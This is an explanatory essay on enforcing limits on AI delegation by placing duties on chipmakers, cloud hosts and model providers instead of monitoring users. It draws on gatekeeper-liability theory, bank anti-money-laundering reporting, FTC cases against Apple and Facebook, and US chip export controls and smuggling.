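# Enforcing AI rules through a few providers instead of monitoring users

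## The proposal and the problem it answers

Chokepoint enforcement means enforcing a rule on people's conduct by placing legal duties on firms they depend on. Governments have long used it outside artificial intelligence (AI). Airlines must check passengers' identities and turn some passengers away, and banks must verify their customers and stop illicit payments. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, cite both examples when they propose similar duties for companies that rent out computing power for AI. In AI, a chokepoint is a stage in the supply chain that most users depend on and few firms control.

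Much of the writing on AI chokepoints concerns the building of very powerful models. Some people would also use chokepoints to regulate how everyone else uses AI, and in particular to limit AI delegation. Delegation means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that a person would otherwise make. Such a limit might require a bank to have a loan officer approve every refusal, or forbid a company to let software fire staff unsupervised.

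### Why limit delegation at all

People are handing more of their commercial, scientific, governmental and personal activities to AI agents, systems that can pursue complex goals with limited supervision (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024, *Visibility into AI Agents*). *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason to limit this delegation. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests largely because they have always needed human labour and thinking. For example, a government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. If AI systems come to do most of the work, that reason weakens, and strikes and boycotts become less effective. This could happen without any AI system seizing power. Each firm or ministry that delegates gains an advantage over those that hold back, and these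 choices together could leave humans with no real influence over institutions that still seem to function. The argument is disputed, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) takes this scenario as one of its two main targets.

Politicians have also called for limits, though not necessarily for the same reasons. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to support the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems, as the Prime Minister's Office reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A principle like this has to become a rule that someone enforces.

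### The enforcement dilemma

If a country or a group of states agrees to limit AI delegation, the limits will be easier to enforce on large organisations than on individuals. Inspectors can visit a bank or a hospital chain, read its records and interview its staff. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, observe that businesses and public agencies often use AI under laws specific to their sector, while individual users typically have no compliance programme.

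There are also many individual users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI early that year. A shopkeeper who lets an AI agent set prices, choose suppliers and answer complaints might save hours each week with no noticeable effect on society, but millions of others face the same choice. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) calls the most extreme form of this problem a "Type-2b vulnerability", in which a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging and the combined effect would devastate civilisation. Bostrom's example is a more severe version of global warming, caused by people driving and felling trees for ordinary reasons such as money and convenience. Whether delegation could do damage on that scale is disputed, but the incentive problem also exists at lower stakes. Kulveit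 and colleagues warn that the more value a limit on AI sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and they expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

To catch small violators, the state would need end-user monitoring, meaning it would directly observe how individuals and organisations use AI. An AI-written decision can look exactly like a human one, and a person who approves an AI's recommendation without reading it has delegated the decision while appearing to make it. The monitoring would therefore have to cover prompts, outputs and working habits, in homes as well as offices. This would be intrusive, and it would conflict with the reason for the limit, because Kulveit and colleagues count AI-assisted surveillance among the developments that could free a state from depending on its citizens' consent.

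If the state instead left users alone and punished only the violations that happened to come to light, it would have to rely on heavy penalties, which are a poor substitute for detection. Suppose delegating against the rules saves a small business £5,000 a year, and the authorities catch one violator in a thousand each year. On a simple calculation, the fine must exceed £5 million to make obeying the rules cheaper than breaking them. No legislature is likely to set such a fine for a shopkeeper, and Curl and Rozenshtein note that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. They add that users can hide behind anonymous accounts, foreign servers and encryption, and that a rule nobody can enforce may be worse than none, because it burdens the people who comply and gives an illusion of oversight.

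A state that enforces AI rules by monitoring users must either watch everyone, which greatly reduces privacy, or watch almost no one, in which case only large organisations and conscientious people will follow the rules.

### How AI reaches its users

The proposed solution depends on how AI is supplied to its users. AI needs computing power, or "compute", meaning specialised chips and the software and infrastructure that run them. "Compute" can also mean an amount of calculation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

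Developers first use compute to train a model. They feed it large amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, until its output improves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first phase of training, which uses the most compute, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Running the finished model is called inference, and it happens every time a chatbot responds to a user. Running a single copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it.

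This difference matters because AI delegation takes place at inference, while existing law mostly covers training. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares that rule with its American and British counterparts and finds that none attaches any obligation to inference.

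Curl and Rozenshtein divide the path from chip to user into seven stages.

| Stage | What happens there | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chip designers and manufacturers | Firms design and make AI chips and the machines that produce them | Nvidia, TSMC, ASML |
| 2. Cloud compute providers ("cloud hosts") | Firms rent out computing power on which others train or run models | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud |
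| 3. Data suppliers | Firms collect and label the data for training | Scale AI, Mercor |
| 4. Model developers ("model providers") | Firms train models and offer access to them or release them | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
| 5. Application deployers | Firms build products on top of models | Cursor, Character.ai, HireVue |
| 6. Enabling platforms | Firms give AI output an effect in the world, by selling goods, finding workers or spreading content | Amazon, TaskRabbit, Meta |
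| 7. End users | Organisations and individuals use the products | Banks, agencies, shopkeepers |

One company can occupy several stages. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, trains models and sells applications. The stages differ greatly in how many firms they contain. *Mapping AI Policy* reports that Nvidia has 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI chip design and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90 per cent of advanced chip production. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that leading chip factories use. Applications, by contrast, span nearly every sector of the economy.

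At the fourth stage, a model provider chooses how to release its model. It can keep the weights on servers it controls and let customers send requests through a website or a programming interface, so every request passes through a system the provider runs. Or it can publish the weights, which it cannot later recall. Anyone can download, run and modify such an open-weight model, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that users can host one privately with no data going back to the provider. Local use means running a model on hardware the user controls, where no provider can observe it, and it is the most obvious gap in any scheme that works through providers.

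### Chokepoint enforcement as the way out

Under chokepoint enforcement, the state leaves the seventh stage mostly alone and regulates earlier ones, chiefly chips, cloud hosting and models. Curl and Rozenshtein see the appeal when users are foreign, anonymous or too many to pursue, because a state can control concentrated infrastructure even when it cannot reach the users. The firms then act as gatekeepers, third parties that can prevent misconduct by withholding something the wrongdoer needs. Internet companies already do this on a large scale. In *Live Encounters*, Natasha Tusikov describes firms such as Google, PayPal and eBay setting rules for hundreds of millions of users, and reports a general view that such gatekeepers regulate more cheaply and efficiently than states could.

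The law could impose quite different duties on providers. A product duty governs how a provider builds, tests and limits its own system. For example, an AI agent for personnel departments might have to wait for a named human's approval before dismissing anyone. An access duty requires the provider to verify, restrict or refuse customers, such as by using the know-your-customer (KYC) checks familiar from banking. A reporting duty requires the provider to watch what customers do and tell the authorities.

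The fullest versions of the argument date from 2024. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest input to AI for a government to control. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold. Very few companies make chips, their output is measurable, and big clusters of them are hard to hide. Heim and colleagues built on this by proposing four roles for cloud hosts: securing AI systems against theft and attack, recording who uses how much compute, verifying customers and their activities, and in some cases cutting off those who break the rules.

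Both papers focus on the most advanced models, and Heim and colleagues target customers whose computing jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A limit on delegation would have to cover far more acts, each much smaller. Ansari thinks extending the checks this way is possible in principle, since the same cloud companies serve both training and inference, but points out that checks designed for a few identifiable customers with long-running jobs would have to handle a very large number of small requests, many of them sent by software.

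A recent episode gives an idea of the method's reach. In June 2026 the US government required the model provider Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its two newest models. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everybody. A few weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 and then published its weights, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*

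### Five premises

As a means of limiting AI delegation, the proposal rests on five premises.

1. Most AI use that matters depends on a few firms. The market shares above are the main evidence for this at the chip stage. Much turns on the words "that matters": the premise allows for some use outside the firms' reach, provided that the delegation people worry about stays within it.

2. Those firms can prevent or detect the restricted conduct. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud hosts can probably tell from billing and basic technical data whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much compute the job consumed. A limit on delegation needs a firm somewhere in the chain to tell, or to settle through the design of its product, whether a human is making the decision.

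3. Small users can be exempt without defeating the rule. Sastry and colleagues make the exclusion of small-scale computing the first of their safeguards, and estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. A provision that frees actors below a set size from a duty is a de minimis exemption. Here it has to spare small users the burden without releasing the very people whose combined choices created the problem.

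4. The scheme intrudes less on users than watching them directly. For identity checks on large buyers of cloud computing, Sastry and colleagues expect almost no burden on consumers' privacy. The claim is harder to make for inference, where, as Ansari observes, checking individual queries touches the user's privacy in a way that checking a training run does not.

5. A few firms are easier to hold to account than millions of users. In a concentrated industry, Curl and Rozenshtein write, regulators have fewer companies to monitor, and those companies have the staff to comply and reputations to protect. They also cite the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that concentrated industries gain outsized lobbying power and capture their regulators.

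Each premise can fail while the others hold, with different consequences. If only the second failed, regulators would hold firms responsible for conduct the firms can neither see nor stop. If only the third failed, the law would bind large companies, but delegation would continue below the cut-off. The fourth could fail even if the scheme enforced the limit well, if model providers read their customers' requests on the government's behalf. A scheme could also be effective and respect privacy but still leave a handful of companies to decide, with little outside check, what everyone else may do with AI.

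## When making a third party responsible works

Legal scholars have tried to work out when it works to hold gatekeepers responsible for other people's misconduct. The standard account of this "gatekeeper liability" comes from *Gatekeepers* (1986), by the American law professor Reinier Kraakman. Kraakman asked when the law should punish people who neither commit misconduct nor mainly benefit from it, but who might have prevented it, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. A company listed on an American stock exchange needs an accountant to sign off its annual report, so an accountant who refuses can hold up a fraud.

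### Kraakman's four conditions

Punishing an accountant for a client's fraud needs justification. Kraakman set four conditions for holding a third party responsible, and Jonathan Zittrain quotes them and applies them to the internet in *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006).

The first condition is that the misconduct is serious and that penalties on the wrongdoer cannot in practice deter it. Online copyright infringement is an example. Before the internet, large-scale copying took a substantial investment in equipment and distribution, so the major infringers were businesses. Once people could copy files for friends and strangers, the same amount of infringement no longer required a business. In 1997 the US Congress let prosecutors charge individuals who shared copyrighted works without seeking a profit, but Zittrain reports that, without more money for enforcement, the law could not bring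 copying back to its earlier level. For minor wrongs, Zittrain notes, a state may prefer to change the rule to fit what people do, much as a college might pave the paths students already walk. One shopkeeper's use of an AI agent looks like a minor wrong, so limiting it is harder to justify than limiting fraud, where each act has a victim.

The second condition is that private incentives to police the misconduct are missing or too weak. Where a firm already has good reasons to act, a legal duty adds little and can even backfire. In the early 1990s, the online service Prodigy removed objectionable messages to appeal to families. When a message on its bulletin boards allegedly defamed an investment bank, a New York court held Prodigy to the demanding standard of a newspaper publisher because it screened what people posted. Its rival CompuServe had won a similar case in 1991 because the court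 believed it could not screen. Other services now had a reason to stop screening, until Congress overrode the Prodigy decision in 1996. Incentives are weaker where the firm profits from the misconduct. For example, a bank that hires a call centre to sell its products earns money from deceptive sales as well as honest ones.

Third, the gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, regardless of what wrongdoers want or what alternatives the market offers them. Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software, lost a copyright case in the US Supreme Court in 2005. Zittrain argues that the decision had no practical impact on the distribution and use of such software. Newer programs connected users directly, often with no central website or service for a court to shut down, so a gatekeeper could fully control its own service and still prevent very little misconduct.

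The last condition is that legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. This depends largely on what the gatekeeper has to find out and how severe the rule is. A shop assistant can check a buyer's age in seconds, but an online service that must remove defamation has to judge whether what one stranger wrote about another is true. Under strict liability, the service would pay for every defamatory message it missed, however careful it had been. Zittrain cites the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani's argument that this would deter too much, and a cautious service would presumably delete lawful messages along with unlawful ones. Kraakman counted such effects on innocent third parties as a further drawback of making gatekeepers liable.

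Kraakman also distinguished several roles for third parties. A bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test. A chaperone monitors and influences a client's conduct over a long relationship. A whistleblower alerts the authorities. In AI, an access duty would make a provider mainly a bouncer. A reporting duty would make it a whistleblower, but it would often need to watch users as closely as a chaperone would to have anything to report. A product duty is more like a method that Zittrain takes from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, in which regulators get firms to change the technology to make misconduct difficult or impossible. Lessig worried that overeager regulators would use this method clumsily and disrupt legitimate uses.

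Kraakman's four conditions do not cover the rights of the people whose conduct is being controlled. Emily Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, criticises traditional gatekeeper theory for treating these people only as sources of misconduct and paying little attention to their rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression. A scheme could therefore meet all four conditions and still be intolerable to live under. The claim that enforcing rules through a few providers intrudes less than monitoring users needs its own defence.

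### Why accountants are weak and app stores are strong

Kraakman's third condition requires a gatekeeper who is both able and willing to act, and hired professionals are often unwilling. They depend financially on the clients they must monitor (Andrew Tuch, *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, 2017), and they may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing. In 2012, for example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, ordered Facebook to hire an outside auditor to certify its compliance with a privacy order. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign, and Facebook could respond by switching auditors (Rory Van Loo, *The New Gatekeepers*, 2020). The law does little to make such advisers more willing to act. *Compliance Gatekeepers*, by Eckstein and Shapira, observes that public enforcers are lenient with corporate wrongdoers that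 relied on outside experts, while legal doctrines block negligence claims against the experts.

Van Loo is mainly interested in gatekeepers in the opposite position. US agencies increasingly require very large companies to police the businesses they deal with, and he calls these companies "enforcer-firms". Drug companies such as Pfizer must ensure that their suppliers and outside laboratories follow health and safety guidelines, and BP must audit the operators of offshore oil platforms. If a supplier breaks the rules, the large company can stop doing business with it. An accountant loses a fee by dropping a client, but here the dropped supplier may lose its market and be ruined. Amazon and Facebook have similar power over sellers and app developers because they control access to customers.

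Enforcer-firms also have people and information that governments lack. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had 416 staff to examine Goldman Sachs, Citibank and many other large banks, while Goldman Sachs alone had about 950 people in compliance in 2016. A large company already knows a good deal about its business partners from its ordinary dealings with them. Van Loo therefore thinks the method suits conduct closely related to those dealings.

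Van Loo is cautious about how well making a third party responsible works. A supplier with many other clients can survive losing one. Several companies that use the same supplier may each leave the checking to the others. Some companies make only a show of checking. In one FTC case, a health care company's representative followed up written reprimands to a telemarketer with a friendly message saying "I just have to cover all bases". Van Loo calls the largest firms untested as outside regulators, whereas for ordinary government inspection he cites a study in which more frequent visits lowered factory pollution by about 3 per cent.

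A model provider earns its money from the people it polices, as an accountant does. But it also has so many customers, like an app store, that it can afford to lose almost any one of them, and it can cut that customer off at once. Whether it behaves more like the accountant or the app store depends on competition. If customers can get a similar model elsewhere without the restriction, a strict provider risks losing everyone who dislikes the restriction, and it will be tempted to enforce as lightly as the regulator allows.

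Van Loo also worries about the power of enforcer-firms. When a US agency makes a rule, it must usually publish a draft and invite comments, and the public can request its records, but a company that writes a similar rule into its contracts has no such obligations. A business that loses access to a platform has little chance of getting a court to review the decision as it would a government's, because US courts seldom treat private companies as arms of the state. Customers can rarely see how a firm enforces its rules, and changing banks or social networks is inconvenient, which makes it hard for them to leave a firm that enforces badly.

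Van Loo warns that a badly designed system would create a large area of unaccountable authority. He also warns that regulators might come to prefer concentrated industries, because big firms are easier to enlist and have more power over others. His main remedy is to have a public agency check the enforcers. For example, when the CFPB examined credit reporting agencies, it found they did too little to monitor the companies that supplied their data. Two years later, it reported that their procedures had improved.

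### How Apple and Facebook policed developers

The FTC has tried this method on Apple and Facebook, with different results. *Fox in the Henhouse*, by Bendix and MacKay, traces how the two companies responded between 2010 and 2020 when the agency told them to police app developers. Neither company had much financial reason to obey. Apple took 30 per cent of developers' sales. Facebook earned almost all its revenue from advertising, and its internal records suggested that apps without access to users' data tended to fail, which made the network less attractive.

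Apple introduced payments inside apps in October 2009. Some developers then built free children's games that required purchases to progress. Neither Apple nor the developers made it clear to parents that entering a password authorised a charge, and Apple did not warn them that it also let a child keep buying for 15 minutes. One child spent $2,600 in a single game. Parents complained when they saw the charges on their bills. News organisations reported the story, members of Congress asked the FTC to investigate, and parents sued. Apple resisted at first. In 2012 the FTC found that the proportion of children's games on Apple's platform offering such purchases had risen from 11 to 30 per cent in ten months. In 2013 Apple settled the lawsuit and began explaining the charges. The next year it agreed to a 20-year FTC order and paid $32.5 million to compensate customers.

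Facebook secretly changed its settings in December 2009 so that an app could collect data about its users' friends as well as the users themselves. The FTC ordered Facebook to describe its data sharing accurately and to verify how third parties protected the data. In 2012 Facebook added a disclosure to its website, but removed it within months and kept sharing the data. Users received no bill that could have alerted them to the sharing. About 270,000 people took a personality test run by the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, which used it to gather data on about 87 million of their friends. Facebook learned of the firm's campaign work in 2015 but suspended its access only in March 2018, after major newspapers published insiders' accounts. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and ordered annual independent privacy audits.

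Bendix and MacKay conclude that technology companies will police their partners only when an alarm, such as customer complaints that reach the press, will predictably expose a failure to do so. Two companies are a small sample, and another possible explanation is that sharing data was worth more to Facebook than children's purchases were to Apple. Part of the evidence that Apple enforced thoroughly after 2014 is that it avoided further investigations, but it could also have avoided them because abuses became harder to notice.

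Even so, the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that a limit on AI delegation would be hard to enforce. Most violations would be as hard to notice as Facebook's, because an AI's decision can look just like a human one. A provider could neglect its duty for years without anyone complaining, unless the law creates another way to reveal violations, perhaps through audits or protection for employees who speak up.

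### What banks must do

Banks are the longest-running test of this method. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, as amended, requires a bank to verify the identity of anyone who opens an account, which is an access duty. The bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day, even if nothing looks wrong. It must also file a suspicious activity report if it identifies a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more, and it may not tell the customer about the report. Both kinds of report go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a US Treasury bureau that gives police and other agencies access to them.

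Banks must file both kinds of report, but a bank that files one may still carry out the transaction. The American system therefore tests how well banks report transactions to the authorities at least as much as how well they block them.

The identity check also has a weakness, because a company can open an account for owners who want to stay hidden. Congress required companies to report their real owners to FinCEN, but in 2025 FinCEN exempted more than 99 per cent of the entities the rule had covered. The American Bankers Association replied that banks alone cannot carry the burden of identifying the owners of risky companies (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). A gatekeeper needs good information to carry out its check well, and some of that information has to come from the state.

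### What the reports achieve

About 335,000 banks and other filers submitted 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Three years earlier the figures were 4.3 million and 20.6 million. Smaller categories bring the 2025 total to about 28.7 million reports, or roughly 78,000 a day. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank critical of the system, points out that the vast majority of these reports involve no suspicion of a serious crime, only a large amount of cash.

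Investigators do use the database. Agencies ran almost 64 million searches of it in 2025. The criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, searched it in 94 per cent of its cases. At the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), 47.6 per cent of active investigations in the organised drug crime programme were linked to at least one report, as were 38.8 per cent of those into complex financial crime and 15.1 per cent of those into international terrorism. The FBI counted 2,795 convictions in 2025 of people connected to the reports.

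These figures are little help in judging how often a report made the difference. Banks file more than 20 million cash reports a year, so many people who handle a lot of cash will be named in one, including people whom the police would have caught anyway. A better measure is the share of investigations that began with a report. At the IRS, this was 11.7 per cent of the investigations opened in 2025. Of those, 89.3 per cent came from a suspicious activity report and 9.2 per cent from a cash report. So suspicious activity reports started about one IRS investigation in ten, and cash reports, which make up three-quarters of all reports filed, started about one in a hundred.

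The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has been particularly critical of the cash reports. Law enforcement agencies used only a small portion of them in the period covered by GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). The rest were not necessarily worthless, because nobody can tell in advance which report an investigator will need. But each unused report still took somebody time to file and put a customer's lawful business into a government database.

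It is much harder to say how much criminal money the system stops. IRS investigations in which the main suspect had at least one report on file led to average seizures of $799 million over fiscal years 2023 to 2025, though again the reports may not have been decisive. FinCEN also runs a programme to recover money from online fraud. Victims and their banks reported $362.6 million to it in 2025, of which FinCEN's partners froze about half and returned $95.5 million. This is a success, but it starts with a victim noticing and reporting the loss, as Apple's customers did, and most money laundering has no such victim.

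The best-known estimate of overall results is much bleaker. Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, calculated that such policies affect less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances worldwide, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times as much as authorities recover from criminals. Both figures deserve some scepticism. Nobody knows criminals' total income precisely, and recovered money is a narrow measure of success, since it leaves out offenders whom the reports helped to convict and those whom the controls deterred. If the rules made laundering twice as expensive, they might be worth having even if the police recovered nothing. But defenders of the system have no good measurement of deterrence either. Official statistics mostly count filings, searches and cases, which can all rise while criminals go on moving the same amount of money.

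Estimates of what banks spend on reports are also rough. The law firm Sidley notes in *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* that FinCEN credits its recent deregulation with $10 billion in savings. That figure covers deregulation in general, not only reporting.

### Over-reporting

Banks have good reason to file too many suspicious activity reports. Suppose writing a report costs a bank $100 and failing to report a real criminal costs it $1 million in penalties. The bank saves money by reporting every customer whose chance of being a criminal is greater than one in 10,000. At that cut-off, it may report thousands of innocent people for each additional criminal. These figures are invented, but real penalties also favor over-reporting. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal year 2025, on TD Bank, a casino and a cash-transport company, while a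 bank that files a needless report in good faith pays no penalty. Tuch's point about gatekeepers who seek mainly to escape liability applies here, except that their caution leads them to report too much instead of too little.

There are too many cash reports for a simpler reason, which is that the Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. An adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and GAO calculates that it would have cut cash reports by at least 90 per cent in every year since 2014. According to a FinCEN analysis that GAO cited in 2020, doubling the thresholds for both kinds of report would have cut cash reports by 65 per cent in 2018 but suspicious activity reports by only 21 per cent.

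Law enforcement agencies told GAO that higher thresholds would deprive them of intelligence and harm investigations. The system has nevertheless begun to lose political support. FinCEN (2026) has proposed letting banks concentrate on higher-risk activity, and in July 2026 lawmakers from both parties pressed its director to raise the cash threshold as well (Neil Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). The Treasury chose that threshold to suit 1972 prices, and it has remained in force for more than fifty years, even though almost everyone agrees that it now catches many ordinary transactions.

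### Closed accounts and Operation Choke Point

A bank can also protect itself by refusing to serve people. If checking a small money-transfer business costs more than the business pays in fees, the bank saves money by closing the account, even if the owner is honest. Banks have closed the accounts of whole groups of customers for this reason, including money-transfer firms and charities that work in conflict zones. Bankers call this "de-risking". Honest customers lose a service they need, and some of the money moves into channels where the authorities see less of it.

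AI providers could easily do the same. When Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in June 2026, it withdrew two models from everyone. A provider that faced large penalties for forbidden delegation might refuse to supply any recruitment software company, even one that keeps a human in charge.

Officials can also take advantage of a gatekeeper's caution. In 2013 the US Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and payment processors that handled money for merchants it suspected of fraud, especially payday lenders. The reasoning was much like Kraakman's. There are many fraudulent merchants, and they can reappear under new names, but nearly all need a bank to collect customers' money.

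The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many American banks, had meanwhile published a list of merchant types it considered high-risk. The list mixed scams with trades that were lawful in much of the country, such as payday lending and the sale of ammunition, tobacco and pornography. A bank that read the list and saw other banks receiving subpoenas had an obvious reason to drop all customers of these types. Officials said they were pursuing fraud. Critics in Congress accused them of using banks to shut down lawful businesses that the government disliked but could not ban. The FDIC withdrew its list in 2014, and the Justice Department declared the operation over in 2017.

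The number of accounts closed because of the operation is disputed, since banks also had commercial reasons to avoid these customers. But the method needed no new law, and merchants who lost accounts had little to appeal against, because the decision was formally the bank's. This is the danger Van Loo describes, and here the government can also deny having made any decision. A law that gave AI providers a duty to refuse customers would give officials the same opportunity unless it also limited what they may ask for informally.

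### Questions for AI chokepoints

Banks only partly meet Kraakman's conditions. Money laundering is serious and hard to deter directly, and banks have little commercial reason to turn deposits away. But criminals can hide behind companies or use cash, and banks struggle to recognise them without suspecting many other people. These conditions raise different questions for each kind of firm in the AI supply chain. The last row of the table covers harm to innocent third parties, which Kraakman also counted.

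| Condition | Chipmakers | Cloud hosts | Model providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misconduct that direct penalties do not deter | How much harmful delegation runs on privately owned chips whose owners inspectors cannot reach? | How much comes from customers who are abroad or use false names? | How much comes from small users whose individual violations are not worth prosecuting? |
| Too little private incentive to police it | Does a chipmaker lose anything if a buyer breaks the rules years after the sale? | Would a host turn away paying customers without a legal duty to do so? | Do reputation and fear of lawsuits already lead providers to build in human approval? |
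| A gatekeeper who can prevent it whatever the alternatives | Can buyers turn to older, second-hand or foreign chips? | Can a customer move to another host or buy its own hardware? | Can a user switch to a laxer provider or run an open-weight model? |
| Detection at reasonable cost | Can a chipmaker learn anything about the decisions that people make with its chips? | Can a host recognise forbidden delegation without reading its customers' data? | Can a provider tell whether a human is really deciding, or design its product so that one must? |
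| Harm to innocent third parties | Which lawful buyers would lose access to chips? | Would hosts drop whole countries or industries to be safe? | Would providers block lawful uses, or report users who have done nothing wrong? |

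## What chipmakers and cloud hosts can see and control

Chips and cloud hosting attract regulators because so few firms supply them. The market shares that Curl and Rozenshtein give for Nvidia and TSMC cover new chips but leave out those that customers already own, which keep working for years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make advanced chips, those below 14 nanometres, in 2023.

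Concentration in cloud hosting is harder to measure, because the large hosts treat the number of AI chips at each location as highly confidential. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, counted locations instead. In October 2023 they examined Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, which together held the great majority of the public cloud market. These hosts had 187 "cloud regions", or clusters of data centres, in 39 countries. AI chips were available in 101 of these regions, 49 of them in China or the United States. Nvidia's newest chip at the time, the H100, was available in nine regions, eight of them in the United States.

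The census is three years old and omits private data centres and Google's own chips. But it suggests that the chips needed to run AI models are more widespread than those needed to train the best ones. Many countries had only older chips, which Lehdonvirta and colleagues consider more relevant to running models than to building them. Most countries had no public cloud region, so their governments would have to enforce any duty on cloud hosts against companies operating abroad.

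### Export licences

Export licensing is the main legal control on AI chips today. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, using performance thresholds to define which chips need a licence. Other controls cover the machines that make the chips.

The rules change often. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026. In January 2026 a rule in the Federal Register made it easier to sell China Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips. Officials now review such sales case by case instead of presuming refusal. The exporter must certify, among other things, that American customers have enough of the chip and that the buyer has adequate security procedures.

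For years these controls also had a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent one in another country. Egan and Heim (2023) pointed out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that no formal mechanism oversaw such rentals. The gap was still a concern in December 2026, when the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

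The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had begun to close this gap two weeks earlier with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Under the rule, a seller needs a licence to supply an overseas data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Sellers and data centres must investigate who owns their customers. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

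The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "large amounts" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder for an operator to stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work across several sites.

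The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. Whether the exemption applies depends on how the chips are used, which a chip seller cannot observe directly. The seller would presumably have to rely on what the data centre and its customers declare.

### Smuggled chips

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Huang blamed a long supply chain, in which several companies' technology goes into computers that others resell to clouds and data centres. He said the smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges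 Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, draws on New York Times reporting to describe its history. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, when it had no customers, no experience running data centres and $5.7 million in cash. Suppliers could ship chips to it without a licence because it was Singaporean on paper.

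Nvidia later tried to inspect the chips, many of which stayed in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installed them. Megaspeed blocked some inspections, and Nvidia's top lawyer put the company on a no-sale list. McGuire dates this to June 2025 and reports that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. The Justice Department is investigating, and the number of chips diverted by any route is unknown.

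Whether or not Megaspeed broke the law, its case shows a weakness in relying on chipmakers to control who gets chips. Nvidia could refuse to sell to a suspicious buyer, but it could not reliably stop other customers from supplying that buyer. It also had little commercial reason to investigate closely, since it had already been paid for any chip that was later diverted. McGuire calls the affair a massive compliance failure and a warning about leaving export enforcement to private companies.

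Export controls can make large quantities of chips expensive and risky to obtain, even if some are still smuggled in. Ansari cites an assessment that the controls have been "mostly successful" in limiting the spread of the most advanced chips. In the 2023 census, no cloud region in China offered the H100, though one expert told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that smuggled chips would probably go to private data centres, where they would attract less notice.

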